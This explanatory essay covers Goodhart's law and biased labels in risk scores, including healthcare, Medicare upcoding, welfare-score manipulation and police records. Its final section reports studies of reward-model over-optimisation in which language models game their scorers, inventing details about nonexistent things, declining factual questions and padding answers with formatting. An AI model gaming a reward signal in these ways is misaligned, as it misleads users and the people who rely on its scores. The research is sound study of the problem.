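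When a decision hides one outcome, another can sometimes partly replace it. Doctors test only some patients for a heart attack, so the test result is a selective label. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, checked whether untested patients with a high predicted risk were in fact safe, since their doctors might have known something that wasn't in the records. Many later had serious health problems, including death. Doctors also tested low-risk patients who gained nothing from it. A natural experiment, based on differences in how often doctors on different shifts ordered tests, supported both findings. Doctors made these errors without an algorithm. A bank has a harder task, because a rejected applicant has no loan to default on.

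### Modelling the problems together

A dataset can contain mismeasured outcomes, treatment effects and selective records at once. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for handling all three. Each person has two true outcomes, G₀ without the treatment and G₁ with it, and two possible recorded outcomes, M₀ and M₁, each either 0 or 1. An analyst sees only the recorded outcome under the decision actually made.

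In their example, a hospital turns a patient away from a care programme. He has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses, so G₀ = 1 and M₀ = 0. In the programme, he would have avoided the heart attack but been wrongly diagnosed with one, so G₁ = 0 and M₁ = 1. The programme therefore affects both his health and the kind of error in his records.

For people with features x and treatment t, the method assumes that

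P(Mₜ = 1 | x) = (1 − βₜ) × P(Gₜ = 1 | x) + αₜ × (1 − P(Gₜ = 1 | x))

where αₜ is the rate of false positives in the records and βₜ the rate of false negatives. Rearranging gives the true risk:

P(Gₜ = 1 | x) = (P(Mₜ = 1 | x) − αₜ) / (1 − αₜ − βₜ)

If a diagnosis record has a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a false negative rate of 30 per cent, and 40 per cent of similar patients have a recorded diagnosis, their true risk is (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.3), or 50 per cent. Guerdan and colleagues build this correction into the model's loss function. They fit the model separately to treated and untreated people, and give more weight to people who received an unlikely decision so that each group resembles the whole population.

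The weighting can't correct for anything missing from the features, so it wouldn't solve the problem of the loan officer's interviews. It also requires everyone to have had some chance of either decision. If doctors had sent every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care, the data would include no such patients treated at home, and reweighting couldn't correct for their absence.

Guerdan and colleagues assume that error rates are the same for everyone who gets the same treatment. This is a more serious limit for the study of label bias, because it rules out errors that vary by race or neighbourhood. They concede that the assumption can be unreasonable, including for the health cost score, and suggest combining their method with others that allow for differences between groups.

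They first tested it on simulated people, for whom they knew all four outcomes. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions of the untreated outcome G₀ from 60,000 cases, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | 40% false negatives only | 20% errors in each direction | 40% false positives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores treatment and recording errors | 54.2 | 54.9 | 46.8 |
| Has the true outcomes but ignores treatment | 61.6 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
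| Allows for treatment but ignores recording errors | 51.4 | 75.1 | 61.9 |
| Full method, estimated error rates | 69.1 | 66.6 | 64.6 |
| Full method, known error rates | 73.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 |
| Trained on the true untreated outcomes | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.9 |

Correcting only one problem often left large errors. But when the false positive and false negative rates were equal, the model that ignored recording errors beat the full method, even when the full method was given the true error rates. Equal error rates pull every probability towards one half without moving it past one half, so they don't change which outcome is more likely. The full method did noticeably worse when it had to estimate the error rates, as it would in most real uses.

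Guerdan and colleagues used data from a 2008 health insurance lottery in Oregon and a job training trial, and altered some of the outcomes to simulate recording errors. When the error rates were known, their method estimated the average effect of treatment about as well as a model trained on the unaltered outcomes. When the rates had to be estimated, the results depended on the assumption used to estimate them. One such assumption was that some people were certain to have the outcome, but the highest predicted risk of a chronic illness in the Oregon data was only about 85 per cent, and the estimates based on that assumption were poor. Because the researchers added the errors themselves, the experiments test the correction but can't show how common such errors are.

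### Accurate predictions that cause harm

A prediction can also harm patients and look more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only patients with a good outlook, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

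An invented example shows what happens to the model's accuracy. Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common. Among patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 per cent survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
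| Survival, slow tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival overall | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A tenth of the patients die sooner because of the new policy, and the AUC rises because the model's predictions of poor survival for patients with fast-growing tumours are now more accurate. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

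Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting with one treatment and one yes-or-no feature, where the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treats people with a good outlook, and the treatment doesn't reduce anybody's chance of that outcome, using the model can't lower its AUC. Using the model is harmful if it takes the treatment away from a group that benefits, or gives it to a group that the treatment hurts. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the model was on past data.

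Whether a change in AUC is good news therefore depends on the policy before and after:

| Whom the hospital treats now | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

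The last row covers a hospital that starts giving a preventive drug to high-risk patients. If the drug works, fewer of them fall ill, so the model appears to overestimate their risk and its AUC falls. Someone who checked only the model's accuracy might withdraw an effective programme.

A calibration check would reveal the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20 per cent of them now survive. But calibration also worsens when a programme succeeds. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if the hospital's decisions didn't change, or changed only where the treatment has no effect. They recommend randomised trials in which only some caregivers have access to the model.

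The radiotherapy example fits causal Goodhart better than the asthma case does, though van Amsterdam and colleagues don't use the term. When the hospital treated everyone, recorded survival was survival with radiotherapy, which the hospital wanted to predict. Once the hospital used the score to withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours, their recorded survival no longer measured that. A model retrained on the new records would predict 20 per cent survival for these patients, giving the hospital a further reason not to treat them. The hospital had also made a separate mistake at the start by assuming that the patients with the best outlook should get the treatment, and more careful labelling would not have corrected it.

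These results come from mathematics and simulation, with no patient data. In the simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to real scores with a similar purpose, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This is evidence that a risky kind of policy is in use, but not that it has harmed anyone.

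### Evidence from tools in use

Guerdan and colleagues looked for a treatment effect in synthetic health cost data released by Obermeyer's team. They classed each patient as high or low on cost and on number of chronic conditions, then compared the 452 patients enrolled in the care programme with the 48,332 who were not. Among patients with few conditions, cost was high for 64 per cent of those enrolled and 37 per cent of the others. Among patients with many conditions, cost was low for 13 per cent of those enrolled and 39 per cent of the others.

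The gap could have arisen because nurses noticed more problems and ordered more care, in which case the programme raised the costs used as its label. But the hospital had enrolled people partly for their high predicted costs, so they would probably have been expensive for their level of illness even if the nurses had changed nothing. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between patients could explain the gap. So few patients enrolled that any effect on the hospital's overall data would have been tiny.

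The Allegheny tool provides stronger evidence that a score can change the decisions behind its label. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) found that the tool and the policies introduced with it halted a decline in the share of children whom the county investigated. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) also lists a lower rate of removals, the label itself, among the county's aims.

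In a summary, Allegheny County DHS (2024) credits the tool with eliminating 32 per cent of the racial gap in investigations and all of the gap in removals within six months. Another analysis of the county's data and a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado also found smaller racial disparities. If these estimates are right, the tool has changed which children are removed from home, and therefore the labels available to any later version. But a smaller gap in removals doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in harm. Researchers would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the county's decisions, such as hospital-treated injuries, from before and after August 2016 to find out whether removals have become a better or worse guide to harm.

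## The view that people respond to the score: inflated diagnoses and manipulated records

Many people think of Goodhart's law as mainly about people changing their records, which the pneumonia patients and loan applicants in the earlier examples did not do. On this view, a statistical pattern can last for years while nobody has a reason to disturb it. It fails when people learn the rule and find it easier to change a record than to change what it describes. Manheim and Garrabrant connect their adversarial variant with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

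People can manipulate either a model's inputs or its labels. An applicant who inflates her income on a form causes prediction error in a model that learned from honest data. A clerk who falsifies the outcomes that a later model learns from changes the discrepancy M − G. Most research on strategic responses concerns inputs, so it is less relevant to biased labels than its frequent references to Goodhart's law suggest.

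### A school, its applicants and their books

Children from homes with more books tend to do better at school. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out that a school couldn't use this fact to choose its pupils for long, because parents would buy books and leave them unread. They model the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant.

1. Jury sees examples of features x with their correct classification h(x), which is 1 or −1, and publishes a rule f.
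2. Contestant, who has features x, sees the rule and can change them to y at a cost c(x, y).
3. Contestant receives f(y) − c(x, y). Jury succeeds if f(y) = h(x), so it is trying to classify the original features correctly.

Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant will pay anything less than 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

Suppose children from homes with at least 100 books will succeed and the rest won't. A book costs 0.04, and families will spend anything less than 2 to get a child admitted. If the school sets its cut-off at 100 books, a family with 51 can buy 49 more for 1.96, so the school wrongly admits children from homes with 51 to 99 books. A cut-off of 149 solves the problem because a family with 100 books will still pay 1.96 to reach it, but a family with 99 would have to pay 2 and won't.

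The school is now perfectly accurate, but a family that already deserved a place may have to buy 49 useless books to get it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this cost to deserving people the social burden, and proves that for a broad class of cost functions an institution can't become more accurate without increasing that burden.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer loses money by removing a web link, which is often the point of the message, but can change the number of words almost for free. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the simulated manipulation was slight and the assumed costs were wrong. The researchers calculated how spammers would respond rather than observing them, so the experiment tests the method but doesn't measure how much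 gaming happens.

### Manipulation that leaves the ranking unchanged

A classifier can remain useful after the public is able to examine it, and the model in Hennessy and Goodhart shows why. Hardt and colleagues write that Goodhart's law suggests the classifier would become useless, which is too strong.

In the simplest version, a bank predicts an outcome by multiplying one feature by a coefficient β. An applicant can raise the reported feature by an amount a, at a cost of (c/2)a², so she chooses a to maximise

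βa − (c/2)a²

Her best choice is to add a = β/c to the feature, which raises her score by β²/c and costs her half as much. With β = 2 and c = 8, she adds 0.25 to the feature and 0.5 to her score, at a cost of 0.25. Hennessy and Goodhart call the increase in the score "Goodhart bias".

The applicant's true circumstances don't appear in the formula for a, so everybody's score rises by the same 0.5. A bank that lends to anyone above a fixed score will make too many loans. But a hospital that fills a fixed number of places from the top of a ranking will choose the same patients as before.

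The bank can also subtract 0.5 from every score. Applicants still have to manipulate their records, because anyone who stopped would score 0.5 lower, so each pays 0.25 and gains nothing. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an inefficient equilibrium, and statisticians who care only about accuracy have no reason to reduce the waste.

Manipulation damages a ranking when some people can do more of it than others. If the difficulty of manipulating a record depends on the percentage change, people with larger true values add more, so the bank has to lower the coefficients instead of subtracting the same amount from everyone's score. If the difficulty also varies between applicants in ways the bank can't observe, the score partly measures how easily each applicant can manipulate records. This bias is similar to the one that unequal access to care causes in the health cost score, but it enters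 through the features rather than the labels.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a form of performative prediction, the theory that also covers patrol feedback. The same mathematics applies whether the organisation or the people it scores change the data, but the four-way taxonomy distinguishes the two cases.

### How Medicare pays private insurers

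The best-documented responses to a risk score come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount for each person to cover their medical bills, instead of paying doctors and hospitals for each service as it does in traditional Medicare. According to HME News' *MedPAC report recommends increased pay for physicians, increased oversight of Medicare Advantage*, the plans had about 34.9 million members and received about $537 billion in a year.

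If Medicare paid insurers the same amount for everyone, they would do best by attracting healthy people. Before 2004, Medicare adjusted the payment mainly for factors such as age, sex and disability, which explained only 1 per cent of the variation in spending. In *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014) studied what happened when Medicare replaced that formula with one based on diagnoses. The new formula sorted about 15,000 diagnosis codes into seventy disease categories and used them to predict a person's spending in the following year. It explained about 11 per cent of the variation.

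Medicare fitted the formula to people in the traditional programme because it didn't require private plans to report their costs. Cost is a reasonable label here because Medicare wants to pay what each person would have cost in the traditional programme, whereas the hospital in the earlier example wanted to know how ill its patients were. The features are the weak point, because insurers report the diagnoses and gain from reporting more of them.

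### Recording more diagnoses

A single claim in a year is enough to put a patient in a disease category, and a more serious version of a disease often brings a higher payment. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a doctor in the traditional programme would record a patient as having diabetes, while a private plan would record the same patient as having diabetes with complications.

The plan's record may be accurate and still lead to an overpayment. If doctors in the traditional programme record complications only when they are severe, the formula's payment for a complication is based on the cost of severe cases. A plan that carefully records mild complications too is then paid for them as if they were severe, even though the same diagnosis now goes with lower costs on average.

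Measuring this effect is difficult because higher scores in private plans could also mean that sicker people join them. Geruso and Layton avoided the problem by looking at the average score of everyone in a county, in either programme. If people merely move between the programmes, the county's average stays the same. If plans record more diagnoses for the same people, the average rises as more of the county joins them:

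county average = 1 + s × d

Here s is the share of people in private plans, d is the extra score a plan generates, and 1 is the average score if everybody were in the traditional programme. If s grows from 20 to 40 per cent and the average rises from 1.02 to 1.04, then d is 0.10, or 10 per cent. The method assumes that people in the counties where private plans grew fastest weren't also getting sicker for unrelated reasons.

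In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) estimate that members of private plans have scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than they would have in the traditional programme. The difference was larger where the insurer and the doctors belonged to the same organisation, which makes sense because insurers depend on doctors to record diagnoses.

This is a clear case of adversarial Goodhart. Medicare chooses the formula and uses it to pay insurers, and an insurer with different aims changes the records. Manheim and Garrabrant would call it a normal cobra effect, in which a regulator rewards a metric and an agent raises it by changing something other than the goal.

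### Enrolling people who are cheap for their score

Insurers can also gain without changing any diagnoses. They have to accept everyone who applies, but they can design their advertising and benefits to appeal to some people more than others. Brown and colleagues argue that the 2004 formula changed which patients were profitable to attract, and illustrate this with three equally common kinds of patient.

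| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer, having chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of attracting this kind of patient | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Payment without diagnoses | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Insurer's profit | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Payment with diagnoses | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Insurer's profit | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

When the payment formula ignores diagnoses, the insurer attracts healthy people, and Medicare pays 3 more than their care costs. Adding diagnoses raises the overpayment to 3.5, because the insurer then attracts people whose cancer is in remission. The better predictor leads to a bigger overpayment because costs vary widely among people with serious illnesses. An insurer that avoided the costliest tenth of people with a risk score of 5 would receive, on average, over $9,000 more per person than their care cost. Thomas Scully, who ran the agency in charge of Medicare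 from 2001 to 2003, made the same point about the old payments: "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000."

Brown and colleagues tested the theory with survey data on Medicare patients, comparing people who joined private plans with those who stayed in the traditional programme, before and after the change. The joiners' risk scores rose relative to the stayers', as the theory predicts, and their costs at a given score fell substantially. For example, Hispanic patients with a history of heart failure cost on average $3,500 less than the new payments for them.

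Overpayments rose by about 9 per cent of Medicare's average spending per person. Medicare also raised payments to all plans at the time to soften the change, so the fall in costs at a given score is more direct evidence of selection. Brown and colleagues found little or no improvement in patients' satisfaction or quality of care despite the extra spending.

The mechanism is regressional but much stronger than in the hospital's care programme. A hospital that selects patients with high scores picks up some of the discrepancy by accident, whereas an insurer that looks for people who cost less than their scores predict selects for it directly. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a non-causal cobra effect and class it as adversarial because the agent doing the selecting has its own aims.

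Enrolment may eventually affect the labels too. If people who cost less than others with the same score leave the traditional programme, the average cost at each score rises among those who remain. Refitting the formula to this group would raise the payment for each diagnosis and increase the overpayments. This would be a selective labels problem, as in lending, though it is an inference from the design of the formula.

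### Official estimates and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, estimates each year how much more the government spends on people in private plans than it would spend on them in the traditional programme. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) puts the difference at 14 per cent, or $76 billion, for 2026. MedPAC attributes roughly 11 percentage points of this to favourable selection, meaning the enrolment of people who cost less than their scores predict.

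Health Capital Topics' *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Under the Microscope* reports that, without either selection or extra coding, the government would have spent about $3 billion less than in the traditional programme. Together, these figures imply that extra coding adds 3 or 4 per cent beyond what Medicare already deducts for it.

Insurers dispute the estimates. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by the agency's own leaders that puts extra coding at only 1.5 to 2 per cent. Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* confirms that the agency's leaders published lower figures. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* adds that the total also includes items such as bonuses for highly rated plans.

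The bigger uncertainty is how much of the selection is deliberate. People who rarely see a doctor may prefer a private plan without anyone trying to exploit the formula. MedPAC says it often can't separate the causes with the available data, but that the payments are too high whatever the cause. The $76 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of the overpayment, but at best an upper limit on the part due to adversarial Goodhart.

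Enforcement has concentrated on diagnoses that the government believes are false. In May 2025, the agency that runs Medicare announced that it would audit every eligible private contract each year, instead of about 60. In September 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down an important rule for such audits. In January 2026, the Department of Justice announced that affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and hospital group, would pay $556 million to settle allegations that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to patients' records after appointments. Kaiser didn't admit liability, so the settlement doesn't prove the allegations. Audits of this kind also couldn't stop an insurer from attracting people who cost less than their scores predict, since every diagnosis in those people's records may be true.

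### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a household survey called SISBEN to decide who could receive welfare benefits. Municipal officials interviewed families about matters such as housing, education and possessions, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100, with poorer families scoring lower. Families who scored below a cut-off were eligible.

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), by the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, examines how families' poverty scores were distributed around the eligibility cut-off. Real poverty varies smoothly across a population, so about as many families should score just below the cut-off as just above it, and in the early years they did. After local officials received the formula in the late 1990s, a sharp excess of families appeared just below the cut-off. The excess was larger where mayoral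 elections were more competitive, which suggests that local politicians were using eligibility to win votes.

The timing is unusually strong evidence that knowledge of the formula mattered, because the score stayed the same while the group of people who knew how to calculate it changed. However, we can't tell from a jump in the number of families at the cut-off which of them had false answers, or whether the family or the official supplied them.

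This is adversarial Goodhart, with the national government as the regulator and local officials who wanted votes as the agents. It is good evidence that people respond to a known cut-off. It isn't evidence about biased labels, because the officials manipulated the inputs to a formula that wasn't learned from a recorded outcome.

### Falsified crime records

Police records are a clear case of people corrupting a label. In 2014, the *Los Angeles Times* found that the city's police had misclassified nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences in one year. In New York, patrol officer Adrian Schoolcraft secretly taped his supervisors in the 81st Precinct, and an internal police inquiry in 2010 confirmed that officers there had downgraded crimes or failed to record them. In a survey by the criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman, more than a hundred retired senior officers from the same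 force said that pressure to reduce crime figures had led some commanders to manipulate them.

If an officer records a robbery as lost property, a model trained on the records underestimates crime on that street. The underestimate will be worst in precincts whose commanders worry most about their figures, so it is a label bias and not random error. Schoolcraft's recordings also captured supervisors demanding quotas of stops and summonses, which add records. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which number the commanders have to improve.

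Corrupted labels are harder to detect than manipulated inputs. If an insurer exaggerates its members' illnesses, the members later cost less than their scores predicted, and anyone with the cost data can see the gap. If police officers record some robberies as lesser crimes every year, a model that predicts few robberies will look accurate, because the test data contain the same false entries.

The officers were responding to the crime figures that their superiors used to judge them, and none of this shows them trying to deceive a predictive model. If a department later trains a model on those figures, the distortion becomes label bias, and the errors the department makes when it first selects places by score are regressional. Los Angeles was using PredPol in the same period, but the version in its trial predicted burglary and car crime, so downgraded assaults would not have affected its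 labels.

### Who the regulator is

Patrols and falsified reports can both make a district's crime figures misleading, but they belong to different variants of Goodhart's law. The variant is causal when the party that chose the proxy and acts on it also breaks the proxy's relation to the goal. It is adversarial when someone with different aims breaks that relation.

| What happened | Regulator | Who broke the relation | What it affected | Variant |
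|---|---|---|---|---|
| A department moved patrols to places with high predicted crime | The department | The department | Labels | Causal |
| Officers downgraded crimes to meet a target | Senior commanders | The officers | Labels | Adversarial |
| Insurers recorded more diagnoses | Medicare | The insurers | Inputs | Adversarial |
| Insurers attracted people who were cheap for their score | Medicare | The insurers | Who joined | Adversarial |
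| Local officials altered survey answers | Colombia's national government | The officials | Inputs | Adversarial |

These classifications are inferences from the 2018 definitions, and some depend on where one draws the boundary of an organisation. Suppose a police chief orders the downgrading himself. The same false database entries can then be classified in two ways. If the chief had chosen the crime figures as his own guide to where officers were needed, he is the regulator and has made his own measure less accurate, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart. If the mayor judges the chief by those figures, the mayor is the regulator and the chief is an adversary.

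The test also shows that the claim that Goodhart's law is chiefly about people reacting to a rule holds only in some cases. It fits Medicare Advantage, where the party that supplies the data earns more when scores are higher. But a police department's patrols can distort its crime records even if every officer reports honestly and no resident has heard of the model.

There is no record of a comparable response to the care-management score. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues report no attempt by patients, doctors or the hospital to manipulate it, and describe no payment that depended on it. Manipulation could have affected the score indirectly, because it used diagnoses from insurance claims and some of the patients had Medicare. If anyone had recorded extra diagnoses to increase Medicare payments, those patients' scores could also have risen. But this would be unlikely to explain the racial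 gap in health, which also appeared in laboratory results that don't depend on diagnosis coding.

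## The view that extremal failures need stronger optimisation than a risk score applies

On this view, extremal Goodhart is a danger for a language model trained to earn high scores, but hardly for a hospital that ranks patients by predicted cost. The language model can write new answers, including some unlike any in the scorer's training data, while the hospital can only choose among people it already treats, so it rarely reaches cases where the usual relation between cost and need no longer holds.

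On this view, admitting the top 3 per cent of patients by risk score is mild optimisation compared with that in experiments that reached over-optimisation, where the goal fell while its proxy kept rising. If the relation between proxy and goal breaks only under optimisation that strong, a risk score will produce regressional effects and nothing worse.

### Measuring selection in nats

To compare strengths, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a selected group differs from the population it came from. If a case x makes up a share π₀(x) of the population and a share π(x) of the selected group, then

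KL = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

This is the average logarithm, across the selected group, of how many times more common each case has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and each extra nat means a selection about 2.7 times stricter.

If a hospital admits the top fraction p, each admitted patient's share of the programme is 1/p times her share of the population, so the divergence is log(1/p). For the top 3 per cent, that is log(33.3), or about 3.5 nats. In best-of-n selection, the equivalent for language models, a model writes n answers to the same question and a scorer picks the best. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the usual formula for the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, as an upper bound.

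| Selection | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| Top half of patients | 0.7 |
| Top 3 per cent of patients | 3.5 |
| Top 1 per cent of patients | 4.6 |
| Best of 256 answers | 4.5 |
| Best of 1,000 answers | 5.9 |
| Best of 8,192 answers | 8.0 |
| Best of 60,000 answers | 10.0 |

By this measure, a 3 per cent cut-off is about as strict as picking the best of 90 answers. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have had to pick about two of its 49,618 patients to reach 10 nats. Some programmes use stricter cut-offs. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of Camden's residents met the entry rule for the hotspotting trial, which is equivalent to more than 5.3 nats.

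*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, warns against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation, because some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting any score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. Picking the top patients and picking the best answer are both selection, so comparing them with each other is more reasonable than comparing either with training. Even so, 4 nats of selection among patients may be more or less dangerous than 4 nats among answers, because the scores have different faults.

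### A goal that rose and then fell

The 2022 experiment studied reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them. Developers normally train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to improve a language model. Human choices are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and treated its scores as the goal. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 90,000 of these labels.

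They then optimised answers against each proxy in two ways: by best-of-n selection, and by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The goal first rose and then fell under both methods. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the goal's gain R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

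Here α describes how quickly the goal improves at first, and β how strongly the improvement reverses. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still fitted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The goal peaks where the slope of its curve is zero, which is at d = α/2β (α²/4β² nats) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Both peaks depend on the proxy. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy but β was smaller for larger ones, so the goal peaked later with larger proxies. The size of the language model mattered much less, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

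This is a problem for the argument from strength because a sufficiently bad proxy can fail long before the ten nats the experiment reached. For a hypothetical proxy with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2, best-of-n selection peaks at 6.25 nats, which is like admitting the top 0.2 per cent of patients. If β is 0.3 instead, it peaks at 2.8 nats, or the top 6 per cent. A 3 per cent cut-off would stop well short of the first peak but would already be past the second.

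The researchers also interpret their results using the four variants. They think extremal Goodhart mainly caused the goal's fall, because optimisation increasingly favours answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its scores are less reliable. They link regressional Goodhart to the initial difference in how fast the proxy and the goal rise. But they inferred the extremal explanation largely from the shape of the curve, and acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also make a goal fall.

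The experiment is less relevant to label bias than its fame suggests, because the gold model supplied both the labels and the goal. The discrepancy M − G was therefore zero, and all of the failure came from prediction error.

### More recent measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they selected from up to 8,192 answers per question. For each proxy, they looked for the number of answers, n, that gave the highest gold score. As they increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement required many times more data.

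They also prove that if the true quality of the possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, K nats of optimisation can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), however good the proxy is. The limit is 2.6 standard deviations at 3.5 nats and 4.5 at 10 nats, so almost tripling the optimisation less than doubles the possible benefit. The amount of training data sets a separate limit. Once selection reaches that limit, more optimisation can add little and risks over-optimisation.

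A proxy's errors can also make it look better than its rivals. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models at up to n = 405, or 5 nats. The standard one gave its chosen answers the highest scores of the three, but a separate gold model rated those answers lowest.

The closest measured parallel to a hospital's cut-off comes from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They used models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and calculated how much of the proxy's gain was real:

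capture index = 1 − (rise in goal / rise in proxy)

An index of 0 means the goal rose as much as the proxy, 1 means it didn't rise at all, and anything above 1 means it fell. Choosing the best of 64 answers is about as strict as using a risk score to admit the top 4 per cent of patients. At that strictness, the index averaged 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. The goal therefore still rose, but by between a sixth and two fifths less than the proxy. This looks like regressional Goodhart and supports the view that milder selection doesn't cause a reversal.

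Reinforcement learning wasted more of the gain but caused hardly any reversal. After 600 training steps, the index ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 across pairings of language model and proxy. In one run, the goal peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty that kept the language model close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues left it out of most of their runs, which may be why their goal fell further.

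Even very strong optimisation of a flawed proxy often does no harm. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated small decision problems, such as finding a path across a grid, and optimised a proxy with gradually increasing strength. Performance on the true goal rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example of a harmless error, in which a proxy overstates the quality of every answer by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly.

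Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. They argue that a reversal is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They report no measurements of their own, and the 19.3 per cent figure counts against a reversal being the default, although it comes from much simpler problems. Their warning about the breaking point applies well to hospitals, which have no direct measure of their patients' need. Gao and colleagues could predict a peak because they had the goal's score for every answer.

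### What training can reach and selection can't

Best-of-n selection can only pick answers that the original model already sometimes writes. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so a rare kind of answer can become common, and the next round of training starts from there. Wang and colleagues observed this with formatting, such as headings and lists. In one pairing of language model and scorer, after 600 steps of training, formatting accounted for 35 per cent of the gain in score that was not matched by a gain in the goal. Picking the best of up to 256 answers from the same starting model produced no such effect.

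In training, the models also learned to exploit the scorers' inability to check facts. The experiment used 300 ordinary factual questions and about 300 questions on made-up studies, laws, companies and other things. Qwen and Llama models served both as the language models and as the scorers.

| Language model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|
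| Qwen, before training against a scorer | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before training against a scorer | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, trained against the Qwen scorer | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, trained against the Qwen scorer | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, trained against the Llama scorer | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, trained against the Llama scorer | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen scorer gave higher scores to confident detail, and the models trained against it invented more details than before. The increase was modest because both had already been inventing details in most of their answers. Training against the Llama scorer changed behaviour much more. These models mostly stopped answering factual questions and instead explained how to look up the answer.

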